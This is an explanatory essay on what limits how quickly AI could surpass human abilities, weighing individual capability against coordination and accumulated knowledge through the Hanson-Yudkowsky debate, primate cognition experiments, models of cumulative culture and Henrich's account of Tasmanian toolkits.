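# What limits how fast AI can surpass human abilities: individual capability, or coordination and accumulated knowledge

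## What the question asks and who answers it how

Researchers use the word *takeoff* for the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Some writers expect a takeoff to last weeks or months, others decades, and much of that difference comes from an older disagreement about why humans can make vaccines and airliners when no other animal can. One explanation is that the individual human mind is unusually powerful. Another is that individual minds are less remarkable, and that the achievements come from what many people store, pass on and organise over generations. Someone who accepts the first explanation will expect AI to pull ahead as fast as machines get better at thinking. Under the second, even a brilliant machine would still have to acquire a huge amount of knowledge and fit into a working division of labour.

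### Individual and collective capability

*Individual capability* is what one person can do alone, given her training, her tools and a set amount of time. For a baker, it is the number and quality of loaves she can bake in a night with an oven, a mixer and what she learned as an apprentice. For AI, the same definition applies to a single running system, with a set amount of computation instead of time. *Collective capability* is what a group can do by pooling knowledge, passing it on and dividing the work. If the baker works with nine colleagues, one can order the flour while another minds the ovens, and all of them can use a recipe book corrected by people who left years ago. Together, the ten may produce more than ten times what she could alone, or less than that if they get in each other's way.

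Individual capability is not cleanly separate from coordination and accumulated knowledge. The lone baker did not invent bread, so much of her "individual" skill is other people's knowledge. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, likewise learns from an enormous body of text that people wrote. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) doubt that "human scale" means anything for a single mind, because human intelligence is already a property of groups. That is a fair warning against using the distinction carelessly, but the distinction is still usable, because one can keep the training fixed, change either the mind or the group, and see which change matters.

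### Better than whom?

"Exceeding humans" can mean at least three things. The statistician I. J. Good used the lowest of the three bars in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which describes a machine that far surpasses any single person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.

A second yardstick is the large organisation. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) for a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. An *artificial superintelligence* (ASI) must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, and do so perhaps ten times faster. The experts are limited to the technology and written culture of 2010 because better tools and textbooks make people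 more capable, which would keep changing the human standard. Without a cut-off date, the group could also, in principle, build a superintelligence first and let it solve the problem.

The third yardstick is all of civilisation. Genewein and colleagues consider and set aside a definition close to this, "human obsolescence", which a system meets when it does about as well alone as with a large group of humans helping.

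The choice of bar changes the question. An AI system could surpass one expert through individual capability, without any coordination. An organisation's performance already reflects teamwork and stored knowledge, so to surpass it, AI must be either one system capable enough to replace all those people or many systems that work together well. Genewein and colleagues allow for both, since a single ASI on their definition may consist of millions of copies. Their experts are also better coordinated than most real ones, which puts the bar above the average corporation. The same line of AI systems might pass Good's bar years before this one, and coordination could matter a great deal in those years.

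### Finding the limit that binds

The *binding limit* is the input whose increase would raise the result most. Raising each input in turn while holding the others fixed shows which one it is. The bakery could make each of its ten staff a better baker, or it could leave their skill unchanged and hire more people or organise the same people better. If the only oven already runs all night, neither change will do much, because the oven is the binding limit.

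Let the result be Y = f(I, C), where I is individual capability and C is collective capability. The test compares (∂Y/∂I)·(I/Y) with (∂Y/∂C)·(C/Y), the percentage gain in the result from one per cent more of each input. Percentages help because skill and organisation share no natural unit, but nobody knows what one per cent more skill is, so cost is often the better common measure. Genewein and colleagues list a version of this among their open research questions, asking whether running more copies of a model produces more intelligence per unit of computation than making the individual model larger. Any answer holds only near the current levels of I and C. In a kitchen limited by its oven, for example, adding a second oven may make the staff the limit.

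In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways for a mind to exceed the human one. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 5*, a *speed* superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and improves when more join or they organise better. A *quality* superintelligence manages intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all. Speed and quality are gains in individual capability.

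The summary also gives a small example of the test, in which someone needs to find one fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one. So individual speed is the limit on this task. The writer suggests more broadly that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at anything, because it can work through the parts in turn and has less communication overhead. Groups bring varied knowledge and approaches, but a single fast system could vary its approach too. The argument seems sound for dividing up a task, but it leaves largely open where the fast mind gets knowledge that nobody has given it.

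Genewein and colleagues instead hold individual ability fixed. They suppose that AI systems level off near the human level while *effective compute*, their measure of computing power that also counts better algorithms, keeps growing. They multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to ten. At that rate, one running copy could become a million in six years. The question is then whether a million median humans in software would amount to a superintelligence. They think this is hard to deny for millions or billions of copies that each also run orders of magnitude faster, but that example increases both speed and numbers, so it can't separate their effects. When only the number of copies increases, they leave open for which kinds of problem a group becomes much more capable than its members.

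"Coordination" also covers two things. AI systems have to coordinate with each other to split up a problem, exchange results and notice errors. They also have to coordinate with human institutions, which approve budgets, run clinical trials and decide whether to trust an answer. Improving one kind of coordination doesn't necessarily improve the other. A thousand AI copies that share every finding within a second still have to wait for an ethics committee's approval. A company that redesigns itself around AI gains little if its AI systems keep undoing one another's work.

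### Better minds or more content

Good's argument for a fast takeoff starts from the premise that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpasses everyone at all such activities will therefore design better machines than people can, and those machines could do the same in turn. Good calls the result an "intelligence explosion" in a passage on organism.earth's page of his quotes. He treats machine design as work for one mind. If it takes a community, a machine could surpass each member without surpassing the community as a whole.

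*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the 2008 blog posts in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over this gap. ("Foom" is their word for very rapid self-improvement.) Yudkowsky separates an optimising process from its products. Natural selection, for example, is a process that produces cats. A cat's brain also learns, but what it learns dies with the cat. Humans pass skills on through language and writing, so the products of their brains accumulate, and Yudkowsky grants that this mattered enormously. But although discoveries speed up further discoveries, the brain that makes them has stayed much the same since the first farmers.

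An AI system that could rewrite its own code would remove that fixed part. Each improvement would then speed up the next, and past growth rates would no longer be a guide. If there were instead drugs that each added five IQ points, Yudkowsky could believe in an economy that doubled every seven years or so, because the basic process would still be in place. He concedes that the argument is "still mere analogic reasoning".

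Hanson's counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, who planned in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. It then lost most of its funding and dispersed, and according to Hanson, its tools never made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson argued that a tool needs a few key ideas plus "thousands of small insights", which usually build up in a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky attributed the difference to how quickly a project's output becomes an input to its next round, but one team's history isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

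Hanson had made the point more neatly ten years earlier, in a mailing-list exchange that Yudkowsky (1998) quotes in *Re: Singularity*. He argued that if half a dozen big insights drove AI progress, someone could write them on one short page, and anyone who understood them would be nearly as good an AI programmer as the experts. Since this is very far from true, Hanson inferred that the field depends on many small insights that take years to learn.

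The two met again for a live debate in 2011. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, his summary on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that their main disagreement was over how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into the general design of thinking are. In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI system finds one such insight, uses it to find the next, and within weeks knows more than the rest of the world put together. This again compares AI with civilisation as a whole. Yudkowsky expected such insights partly because people's mental abilities share a common IQ factor and because the invention of science sped up many fields at once. Hanson answered that the IQ correlation could come from who marries whom or from general brain chemistry. He thought science needed enough people communicating with one another, not a new kind of brain. He expected superintelligences to exist one day, but thought their abilities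 would come mainly from vast mental content and computing power.

A reader's comment under the Overcoming Bias post points out a gap in Hanson's argument. If the best human researcher produces H small insights a week, the first AI researcher to do better might produce ten or a hundred times H. A machine can collect knowledge quickly even if it comes in thousands of small pieces, so Hanson's conclusion about speed doesn't follow from his premise about the size of insights without a further claim about how fast one system can gather them. Later language models don't settle the disagreement, because their knowledge comes from a huge mass of human text, much as Hanson would expect, but they absorb it through a fairly general learning method, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view.

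### Society as the engine

Evans and colleagues disagree with Good more than Hanson does. They hold that each earlier "intelligence explosion" produced a new social unit of thinking without changing individual brains. Language let knowledge accumulate, so each generation didn't have to rebuild it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then coordinated people over periods longer than a lifetime. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who ran a grain accounting system without understanding its role in the economy, so that the system was, in effect, smarter than he was. They expect the next explosion to come from societies of people and AI systems, and want as much effort to go into institutions for AI agents (models that use tools to work through a task in many steps) as into the agents themselves.

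The essay is a few pages long and asserts its historical claims more than it argues for them. Its evidence from AI is a study by some of the same researchers, who found that models trained to reason carry on something like an internal debate, and that prompting more of this debate improved their accuracy on hard problems. But a debate inside one running model counts as individual capability under the definition used here. The study shows that thinking works well in the form of a conversation, but not whether many separate systems gain more from one another than they lose in coordinating.

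Genewein and colleagues decline to choose between the two answers. They describe three routes by which AI could improve AI, each with a counterpart in human evolution. The first, which they call genetic, is better design of code, training methods and chips. The second, memetic, is stored knowledge, meaning any paper, proof, tool or note that saves someone effort later. In the third, the cooperative route, specialists free up resources, which the group spends on growing and specialising further. The last two are easy to confuse, so the researchers give the example of Einstein, who would not have produced general relativity if he had needed to farm for his food, even with every physics text then in print.

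For people, most recent progress came through the second and third routes, because genes change slowly. Genewein and colleagues think design could matter much more for AI, because its code can be revised quickly. They are unsure about cooperation. In today's groups of AI agents, the specialisation is often superficial, frequently just the same model given different instructions, and the gains often come from working in parallel. The routes also strengthen one another. What one generation of models writes can be used to train the next, which turns collective knowledge into individual capability.

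### Why neither answer gives the speed

Suppose Hanson is right that accumulated knowledge is the limit. AI would then progress more slowly if machines had to build their own institutions from nothing, including ways to check claims, keep records and divide up work. Human societies took a very long time to do this. But a person has to compress what she knows into words, which the listener must then interpret, whereas AI systems can copy themselves whole and exchange what they have learned far more fully. Genewein and colleagues find it plausible that the culture of superintelligent machines would eventually evolve much faster than ours. In that case, coordination and accumulated knowledge would be the limit that machines could relax most easily, and would speed up their progress.

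If individual ability is the limit, takeoff could also be fast or slow. It is fast if machines keep raising that ability and slow if they can't, however many copies run. One possible ceiling is what Genewein and colleagues call the *abstraction barrier*, the hypothesis that systems which learn mainly from human concepts cannot form new ones from raw data. It might hold each system near the human level, so that progress could come only from increasing the number of systems and improving how they are organised.

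The speed of an AI takeoff depends on how hard it is for machines to increase whichever input limits progress, and that may differ a great deal from how hard it was for people. Hanson could therefore be right about why humans succeeded but wrong to doubt a takeoff of weeks. Yudkowsky's view of minds could likewise be correct even if he misjudges how soon a machine will learn to improve its own.

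## What the gap between humans and other apes shows

Much of the disagreement about why humans succeeded is about how to interpret the comparison with chimpanzees. A fairly small biological change separates the two species, and an enormous difference in power followed. People who expect a fast takeoff think something similar could happen with machines. Their critics answer that the change was mainly in how knowledge passes from one individual to the next, and that AI has had this benefit from the start.

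### A small change and a large gain

The argument is that a modest gain in brainpower seems to have brought a vast gain in what humans can achieve. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains (some writers say four), and the last common ancestor of the two species lived some six million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards. Yet humans have landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees use simple tools for tasks such as cracking nuts. AI developers can triple the computing power behind a model in a tiny fraction of six million years, so if machines follow the same pattern, a system somewhat below human ability could be followed within months by one far above it.

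Yudkowsky gives the fullest version of this argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), and he puts little weight on brain size. If making the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early member of the human lineage, four times larger had been enough to produce a human, evolution would probably have done so sooner, because organs can change size quickly under selection. Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference to better algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information. But he thinks the fourfold increase is still evidence against the view that each further step in intelligence takes exponentially more computing power, because evolution didn't need a brain a hundred times larger to produce humans.

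He also argues from the brain's energy use, which is roughly a fifth of the body's total. Suppose a mutation gives the brain a better algorithm, so that it can do the same work with less energy. If extra thinking brought little benefit, the brain should then shrink, much as a household with enough light spends less on electricity after buying efficient bulbs. Brains in the human lineage grew instead, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable.

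The argument also uses the mathematics of how mutations spread. A mutation that gives its bearers a reproductive advantage of s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so in a population of N. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has about a 6% chance of spreading to everyone, which would take about 875 generations. If each improvement to the brain had brought a much smaller advantage than the last, most improvements would have died out and the rest would have spread very slowly. Yudkowsky sees no such slowdown in the fossils, since the evolution from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years and the evolution from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took about 1.8 million.

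He grants that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over that time, which would make later progress look easier than it was. Reproductive advantage is also an imperfect measure of thinking ability. If everyone wants the cleverest mate, being slightly cleverer than a rival can bring a large reproductive advantage, but an AI system gets no such bonus for being slightly better at biology.

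Evolution shaped brains from outside, under fairly steady pressure. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky expects a machine that rewrites itself either to get stuck or to start growing very fast, with little chance of an outcome in between.

The argument so far concerns the brain, but the Moon landing took many people working together. Yudkowsky is well aware of this problem. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees and communicate much better, and whatever part of human achievement is due to numbers or writing can't also be credited to individual intelligence. The mutation argument may be right about how brains improved and still explain little about why humans were able to build rockets.

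### Tests on children and apes

The *cultural intelligence hypothesis* attributes most of the gap between humans and other apes to *social learning*, or learning from others by imitation, teaching or language. On this view, humans evolved special skills for social learning, and children use them to acquire most of what later makes adults seem so clever. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this against the rival idea that humans are better at every kind of thinking. The rival idea predicts that small children will beat apes by a similar margin on all tasks, while the cultural hypothesis predicts that at some age before schooling, children will be well ahead on social tasks and about level on the rest.

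The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the orangutans six. Ten tasks involved objects, such as tracking a reward under a moving cup, and six involved other individuals.

| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
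|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks, average | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward by its noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Social tasks, average | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone do it | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Following a person's gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |
| Pointing to a cup to get the reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The average scores fit the cultural hypothesis well, but the results on individual tasks fit it less well. Children did much worse than chimpanzees on the stick task but better on the physical tasks where they had to judge cause and effect before touching anything. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctive human skill may therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

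The size of the social gap also depends heavily on the copying task. The social average gives equal weight to three groups of tasks, and one group consists only of this task, which has three trials. Without it, the gap between children and chimpanzees shrinks from 38 percentage points to about 20, though the children are still clearly ahead. Participants could also score by guessing on nine of the ten physical tasks but only two of the six social ones. This raises weak performers' physical scores and makes it easier for two species to get similar scores on the physical tasks.

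Researchers have since given all or part of the battery to ten other primate species and several parrots, according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 18 macaques and baboons and found results largely comparable with those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports similar results for ravens. These animals may differ little in general intelligence, or the battery may be too coarse to detect the differences. If it is too coarse, it could also have missed a human advantage in physical reasoning.

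The social gap may be narrower than the 2007 scores suggest. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes experiments in which chimpanzees knew that an object was gone but still looked in anticipation towards the place where someone wrongly believed it to be. This suggests that chimpanzees have at least some grasp of what others believe.

### A puzzle box in three stages

A child who copies her teacher perfectly learns only what the teacher already knows. *Cumulative culture* is know-how that builds up over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012) looked for a small-scale version of this using a puzzle box with three stages. Sliding a door revealed a small reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning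 a dial gave access to the best. The rewards were carrot, then apple, then grapes for chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys, and increasingly attractive stickers for children.

Each group shared a box, so its members could learn from one another's discoveries. After 30 hours, one of 33 chimpanzees had solved the third stage and four more had reached the second. The researchers also trained one female in each of four other groups to demonstrate all three stages, but this didn't help the others much. No capuchin solved the third stage in 53 hours. Of the 35 children, aged three and four, 15 solved it within two and a half hours.

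Dean and colleagues compared eight explanations. They found no sign that four of them held the animals back: theft of rewards, dominant individuals monopolising the box, others ignoring low-ranking inventors, and contentment with the easy reward. The other four, teaching, language, imitation and generosity, went together with success. The researchers counted 23 cases of one child instructing another ("push that button there") and 215 of a child giving away a sticker, but they never saw an ape or monkey voluntarily hand over food. Children who received more instruction got further (a correlation of 0.60), and the correlations for gifts and copying were 0.54 and 0.41. Every child who solved the third stage had benefited from at least one of the three.

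It is hard to infer a cause from these correlations. The researchers argue that the receiver's own cleverness can't explain the instructions and gifts, because these came from other children. But a child who spent more time at the box would have had both more practice and more chances to receive help. The experiment also doesn't show that a child working alone would have failed, since all the children worked in groups. *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, subtitled "case not closed", is a later paper on the same experiment.

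In Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, the chimpanzee researcher Victoria Horner points out that chimpanzees can imitate and help one another, and that there are hints of teaching when they crack nuts. She thinks cumulative culture is extremely rare outside humans, if it exists at all, but doesn't accept that the data prove chimpanzees lack it completely. If she's right, the human lineage may have become much better at something its relatives can do a little.

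### How brains and culture could grow together

Learning from others is of little use until somebody knows something worth copying, and a large brain wastes energy unless it has plenty to store. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli, Chudek and Henrich, 2018) uses a simulation to find out when a species overcomes this problem. Simulated individuals are born, learn alone or from others, sometimes move to another group, and then survive or die. A larger brain can hold more useful knowledge, which improves survival, but it needs more food and makes birth harder. The researchers vary how accurately knowledge passes between individuals, how well individuals learn alone, how useful knowledge is in the environment, and how much a few individuals dominate reproduction.

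Under the right conditions, a feedback loop starts. When a group has useful knowledge, its members benefit from brains large enough to hold it. Larger brains allow the group to keep more knowledge, which makes social learning even more useful. Selection favours longer childhoods, which leave more time to learn, and larger groups, which offer more people to learn from. The loop leads to cumulative culture only in a narrow range of settings. Copying has to be accurate, knowledge has to bring large benefits in the environment, reproduction has to be spread fairly evenly, and individual learning has to work well enough to supply the first things worth copying. Individual capability is therefore essential in the model, even though culture drives most of the later growth.

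Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, likewise put faithful copying at the centre. A formula much simpler than either model shows why. Let each generation pass on a share τ of its know-how K and add an amount g through its own efforts:

K(next generation) = τK + g

The stock settles where losses and additions balance, at K = g/(1 − τ). It settles at 2g if people pass on half of what they know, 10g if they pass on 90%, and 100g if they pass on 99%. The stock grows with the share passed on because each invention survives longer.

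This also lets us apply the test for the binding limit. Raising g by one per cent always raises the final stock by one per cent. Raising τ by one per cent raises the stock by about τ/(1 − τ) per cent, which is one per cent at τ = 0.5 and about nine at τ = 0.9. So individual invention is the limit until people pass on more than half of their know-how, after which copying is. A species that copied slightly better than its relatives could end up with far more know-how without being much more inventive. The formula ignores how much one person can learn in a lifetime, which would eventually cap the stock, and population size, which affects how easily groups lose skills.

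### Whether AI still has such a jump ahead

Most of what animals learn dies with them, as with Yudkowsky's cat. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second for twenty years, it makes about 1.26 billion adjustments in the time evolution needs for one round of selection. If culture preserves just one ten-thousandth of the result, the next generation inherits the equivalent of about 126,000 adjustments. The rates are guesses, and an adjustment in a brain isn't equivalent to a round of natural selection. But the difference is so large that passing on knowledge would have sped up progress enormously, even if brains had not improved.

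Some writers on AI conclude that the human jump is a poor guide to machines, because AI development has no comparable waste to remove. Developers put most of the computation into training one large model on text that generations of people have left behind, rather than training millions of models, deleting everything they learned and keeping only a slightly better blueprint. Human ancestors had little skill at learning from a culture and no culture worth learning from, and each lack helped to preserve the other. Language models had the text from the beginning, so training could reward every small improvement in using it. The amount of human knowledge also stays roughly the same during AI development, at least until AI adds much to it. On this argument, AI progress should be gradual.

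This is a strong objection to the simple chimpanzee argument, since it names a cause of the human jump that AI developers can't repeat.

 

However, how much a learner gains from a fixed library depends on the learner's ability. The apes in Herrmann's study had grown up in close contact with people, and most of them still failed to copy a solution that someone had just shown them. An imagined speaker in Yudkowsky's paper argues that even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years. A better learner might likewise get far more out of the same text than today's models do. Language models have so far improved fairly steadily at using what people wrote, which counts against a sudden leap in comprehension. That progress is weaker evidence about systems that have absorbed most of the text and have to work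 out what it doesn't contain.

Human capability jumped again after culture began. People with much the same brains took up farming and later built factories, and Evans and colleagues count several such jumps. These jumps help critics of the chimpanzee argument by showing how much can change without better brains. But they also undermine the idea that sharing knowledge brought only a single gain. In a debate Yudkowsky stages, one side suggests that the first 1% of the ability to accumulate knowledge might be worth more than the remaining 99%. The other asks why, in that case, the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing did. In the formula above, the last few percentage points are worth the most. Yudkowsky concedes that growth records can hardly settle the matter, but he is "extremely skeptical that all the big thresholds are already in our past". The fuller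 exchange of knowledge between machines that Genewein and colleagues expect could be a threshold that still lies ahead.

In the cultural brain model, individuals need each other partly because large brains are hard to sustain and give birth to, and because everyone dies. An AI system's size isn't limited by birth, and it need not lose what it has learned after a few decades. It would still need human text to avoid rediscovering everything, but after that, one long-lived system might accumulate knowledge that humans could only build up over many lifetimes.

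### What apes can and can't settle

Experiments with animals can show whether small children are ahead of apes in general or mainly in learning from others. The results so far favour the second view, subject to the reservations about the test battery. Experiments can also show whether apes build on one another's solutions when they get the chance. They provide much less evidence on whether adult humans learn better on their own than adult apes do, which matters more for the takeoff argument.

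The children in Herrmann's study were toddlers, with most of their development ahead of them. They already matched ten-year-old chimpanzees on physical tasks, but the test can't show how much of their later lead will come from schooling and how much from a maturing brain. They had also been talking for about a year and had lived among adults who name things and show how they work. Some of their social skill may therefore be a result of social learning as well as a cause of it, and social learning may have raised their physical scores too. A clean comparison would need healthy adults who grew up without any culture. Children who grew up in isolation do badly at most things, but they also lacked ordinary care, so their difficulties are weak evidence of what a healthy human brain can do alone.

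*Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compares two closely related species. Sumatran orang-utans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones and have more opportunities to learn from each other. In zoos, where both live under similar conditions, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems, as expected if selection for social learning also improves individual learning. The Sumatrans also explored more cautiously, so temperament may explain part of the difference. If human ancestors followed the same path, culture improved their individual brains, and evidence for the cultural hypothesis is not evidence that humans learn poorly alone. *Beyond social learning* adds that researchers often treat social learning as a behaviour without examining the mental processes behind it. If those processes include memory and attention, then copying ability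 and intelligence overlap.

Studies of apes can't test other premises. Only one species has developed cumulative culture on the human scale, and a single case can't show how often small changes in a mind lead to large changes in power. Studies of apes also can't show the returns to intelligence above the human level. Yudkowsky expects plenty of room for improvement there because people reason badly in many known ways and because computers can run long calculations without error. These reasons come from psychology and computer science and don't depend on the comparison with apes.

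## How groups build up and lose know-how

Since nobody can raise people without a culture to see how they manage, we can look instead at healthy adults who ended up in a place where their own culture was little use. *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2023), describes one such case. In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain and a party of experienced frontiersmen, 27 men in all, set off across the Isthmus of Darien in Panama to look for a canal route. They ignored the advice of the Cuna, who lived there, and soon ran short of food. When their fishhook broke they couldn't make another, and they also failed to make the spears, fish traps and canoes that the Cuna made routinely. They poisoned themselves with plants and a toad. Most stayed alive on palm nuts, which ruined their teeth. Six had died by the time a British survey team, travelling in Cuna canoes with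 Cuna guides, found the rest.

Henrich concludes that people depend on know-how that no single brain produces, even for hunting and gathering. In his interview with the podcaster Patel, *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, he adds the example of an expedition in Australia whose camels escaped. Central Australia now has many wild camels, because a camel can smell water from a mile away and digest plants that would poison a person.

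The experience of Strain's party shows that intelligence and general experience can't quickly replace local knowledge. It is weaker evidence about what able people could work out over a longer period, since starving men have little time to experiment. Stories about lost explorers also leave out the parties that coped.

Henrich argues more broadly that a society works as a *collective brain*. Larger populations with more contact between members invent faster and can sustain more complex technology, even if their members are no cleverer than anyone else. A group that shrinks or loses contact with its neighbours could therefore lose useful know-how.

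### Copying the best, badly

The formula in the last section balanced what a generation loses in copying against what it adds, but left out the size of the group. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) includes it. Suppose N people practise a craft such as making nets, and each newcomer tries to copy the best net-maker. The most likely result is a skill lower than the expert's by α. But learners' results vary, with a spread of β, and a few end up better than the expert through luck or experiment. If the next newcomers copy the best of these, the craft can improve even though nearly every newcomer falls short of the expert.

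Henrich assumes that skills follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. Its average lies 0.577β above its peak, and the best of N people lies, on average, β(0.577 + ln N) above the peak, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the peak is now at m, the steps are:

average skill now = m + 0.577β

best skill now = m + β(0.577 + ln N)

average skill after copying = best skill now − α + 0.577β

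Subtracting the first line from the last gives the change in average skill:

Δ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the loss from copying. The second is the gain from having many varied learners and choosing the best as the next one to copy. Skill holds steady when the two cancel out, which happens at N = e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is seven times β, the threshold is about 616 learners, and any smaller group gets worse at the craft. The table gives the threshold for four crafts and the change in skill per generation, in units of β, for two group sizes.

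| α/β (difficulty of copying) | Learners needed | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 227 | +2.9 | +1.5 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9 | +0.5 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.1 | −1.5 |

When the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, progress slows in the two easier crafts, but the third goes from slow progress to decline. Henrich therefore expects a shrinking group to lose its hardest skills while it keeps improving its simple ones. Taken literally, the formula implies that a declining skill will decline forever. He supposes that people instead switch to tools that are easier to copy, until the tools they have left are simple enough for a group of their size to maintain.

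The model also allows a version of the test for the binding limit. At the threshold of 616 learners, one per cent more learners adds about 0.01β to the change in skill. Either cutting the copying loss or raising the spread by one per cent adds 0.07β. The number of learners matters much less than the quality and variety of learning because it enters the model only through a logarithm.

Many people learn from their parents rather than from the most skilled person in the group. Henrich accounts for this by having a share p of learners copy the most skilled person while the others copy their parents. This multiplies the whole expression by p, which slows progress or decline but doesn't change the threshold group size. This holds only if children lose no skill, on average, when they copy their parents. If they lose as much as other learners, the threshold rises to roughly 616/p, because the next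 expert will nearly always come from among those who copied the last one. With half the learners copying their parents, the group would need to be about twice as large.

### Tasmania's missing tools

Henrich built the model to explain why Tasmanians had so few kinds of tools. People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut the island off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, nets and sewn canoes. Henrich starts with an estimated 4,000 Tasmanians and leaves out children, people too old to take up new crafts and the sex that doesn't practise a given craft, which gives about 800 learners.

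The archaeological record shows some of this change. At a site called Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool 3,000 years later. Bone tools then disappear from the record. Over the same period of isolation, the stone tools became smaller and finer. The model predicts this combination if bone tools were harder to make than stone tools.

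Other researchers have suggested that the Tasmanians gave up fishing and sewn clothing because these weren't worth the effort in their climate. Henrich responds by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, which lies further south and has a similar cold, windy coast. People there fished with nets and barbed spears, sewed capes and leggings, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven different tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north. Henrich also considers random loss, in which the few people who know a craft happen to die without passing it on. He objects that such losses should affect simple tools as well as complex ones, and that someone should have reinvented the useful tools over thousands of years.

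Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute the evidence behind the Tasmanian case. They argue that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. The longer list of missing tools includes many that the islanders may never have had, and Henrich himself writes "lost, or never developed". Whether the Tasmanians once fished is also in doubt, because another archaeologist has proposed that the old fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich replies that seal bones continue through the later layers but fish bones don't.

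Bone points were also easy to make: one breaks a long bone and rubs the end on something rough. Vaesen and colleagues list harder things that Tasmanians kept doing afterwards, such as weaving baskets, building waterproof shelters, mining ochre and learning a large repertoire of songs and dances. The list also includes "seaworthy bark canoes", though Henrich describes Tasmanian watercraft as crude rafts that women had to swim alongside and pull.

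Henrich and eight co-authors, including Boyd, replied in the letter *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* and a long appendix. They left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and wrote that little depends on this one example, but they asked critics to consider the bone tools as part of a whole package. Some of the tools were probably used to make winter clothing. If the Tasmanians forgot how to tailor, they would have had no reason to keep making those tools, however easy they were to make. This is plausible, but it makes tailoring the skill that was lost, and tailoring left much less behind for archaeologists to find. Tasmania is good evidence that a small, isolated population can live for thousands of years with few tools, but rather weak evidence that copying errors were the reason.

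### Counting tools on other islands

Testing a theory about population size requires comparing more than one island. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Kline and Boyd compared ten groups of fishers and farmers in the Pacific and found that larger populations had more complex toolkits. A second study, of 45 small farming and herding societies on several continents, found the same pattern.

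Vaesen and colleagues count these as the only two successes among eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. In the other six, population size made no difference once the rivals were included. Four of those six found a link only with environmental risk, roughly the danger that the food supply will fail. People who would go hungry after a failed hunt may put more work into their equipment. Even the two successes could have another explanation, because larger societies also have more specialists. A full-time blacksmith gets more practice than a farmer who occasionally mends a tool, and her society's toolkit could become more complex for that reason alone. This would still be a collective advantage, but it would come from division of labor rather than from having more people to copy.

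Henrich and colleagues dispute the count. They say that several of the six failures use the same or very similar data, and that one contains no test. They also cite eight studies that Vaesen and colleagues left out, including work on languages and on rates of innovation in cities. Their main objection is that the failed tests used census figures, but the theory is about the number of people who share information. For example, a band of 200 people may be learning from thousands if it trades and marries with its neighbours.

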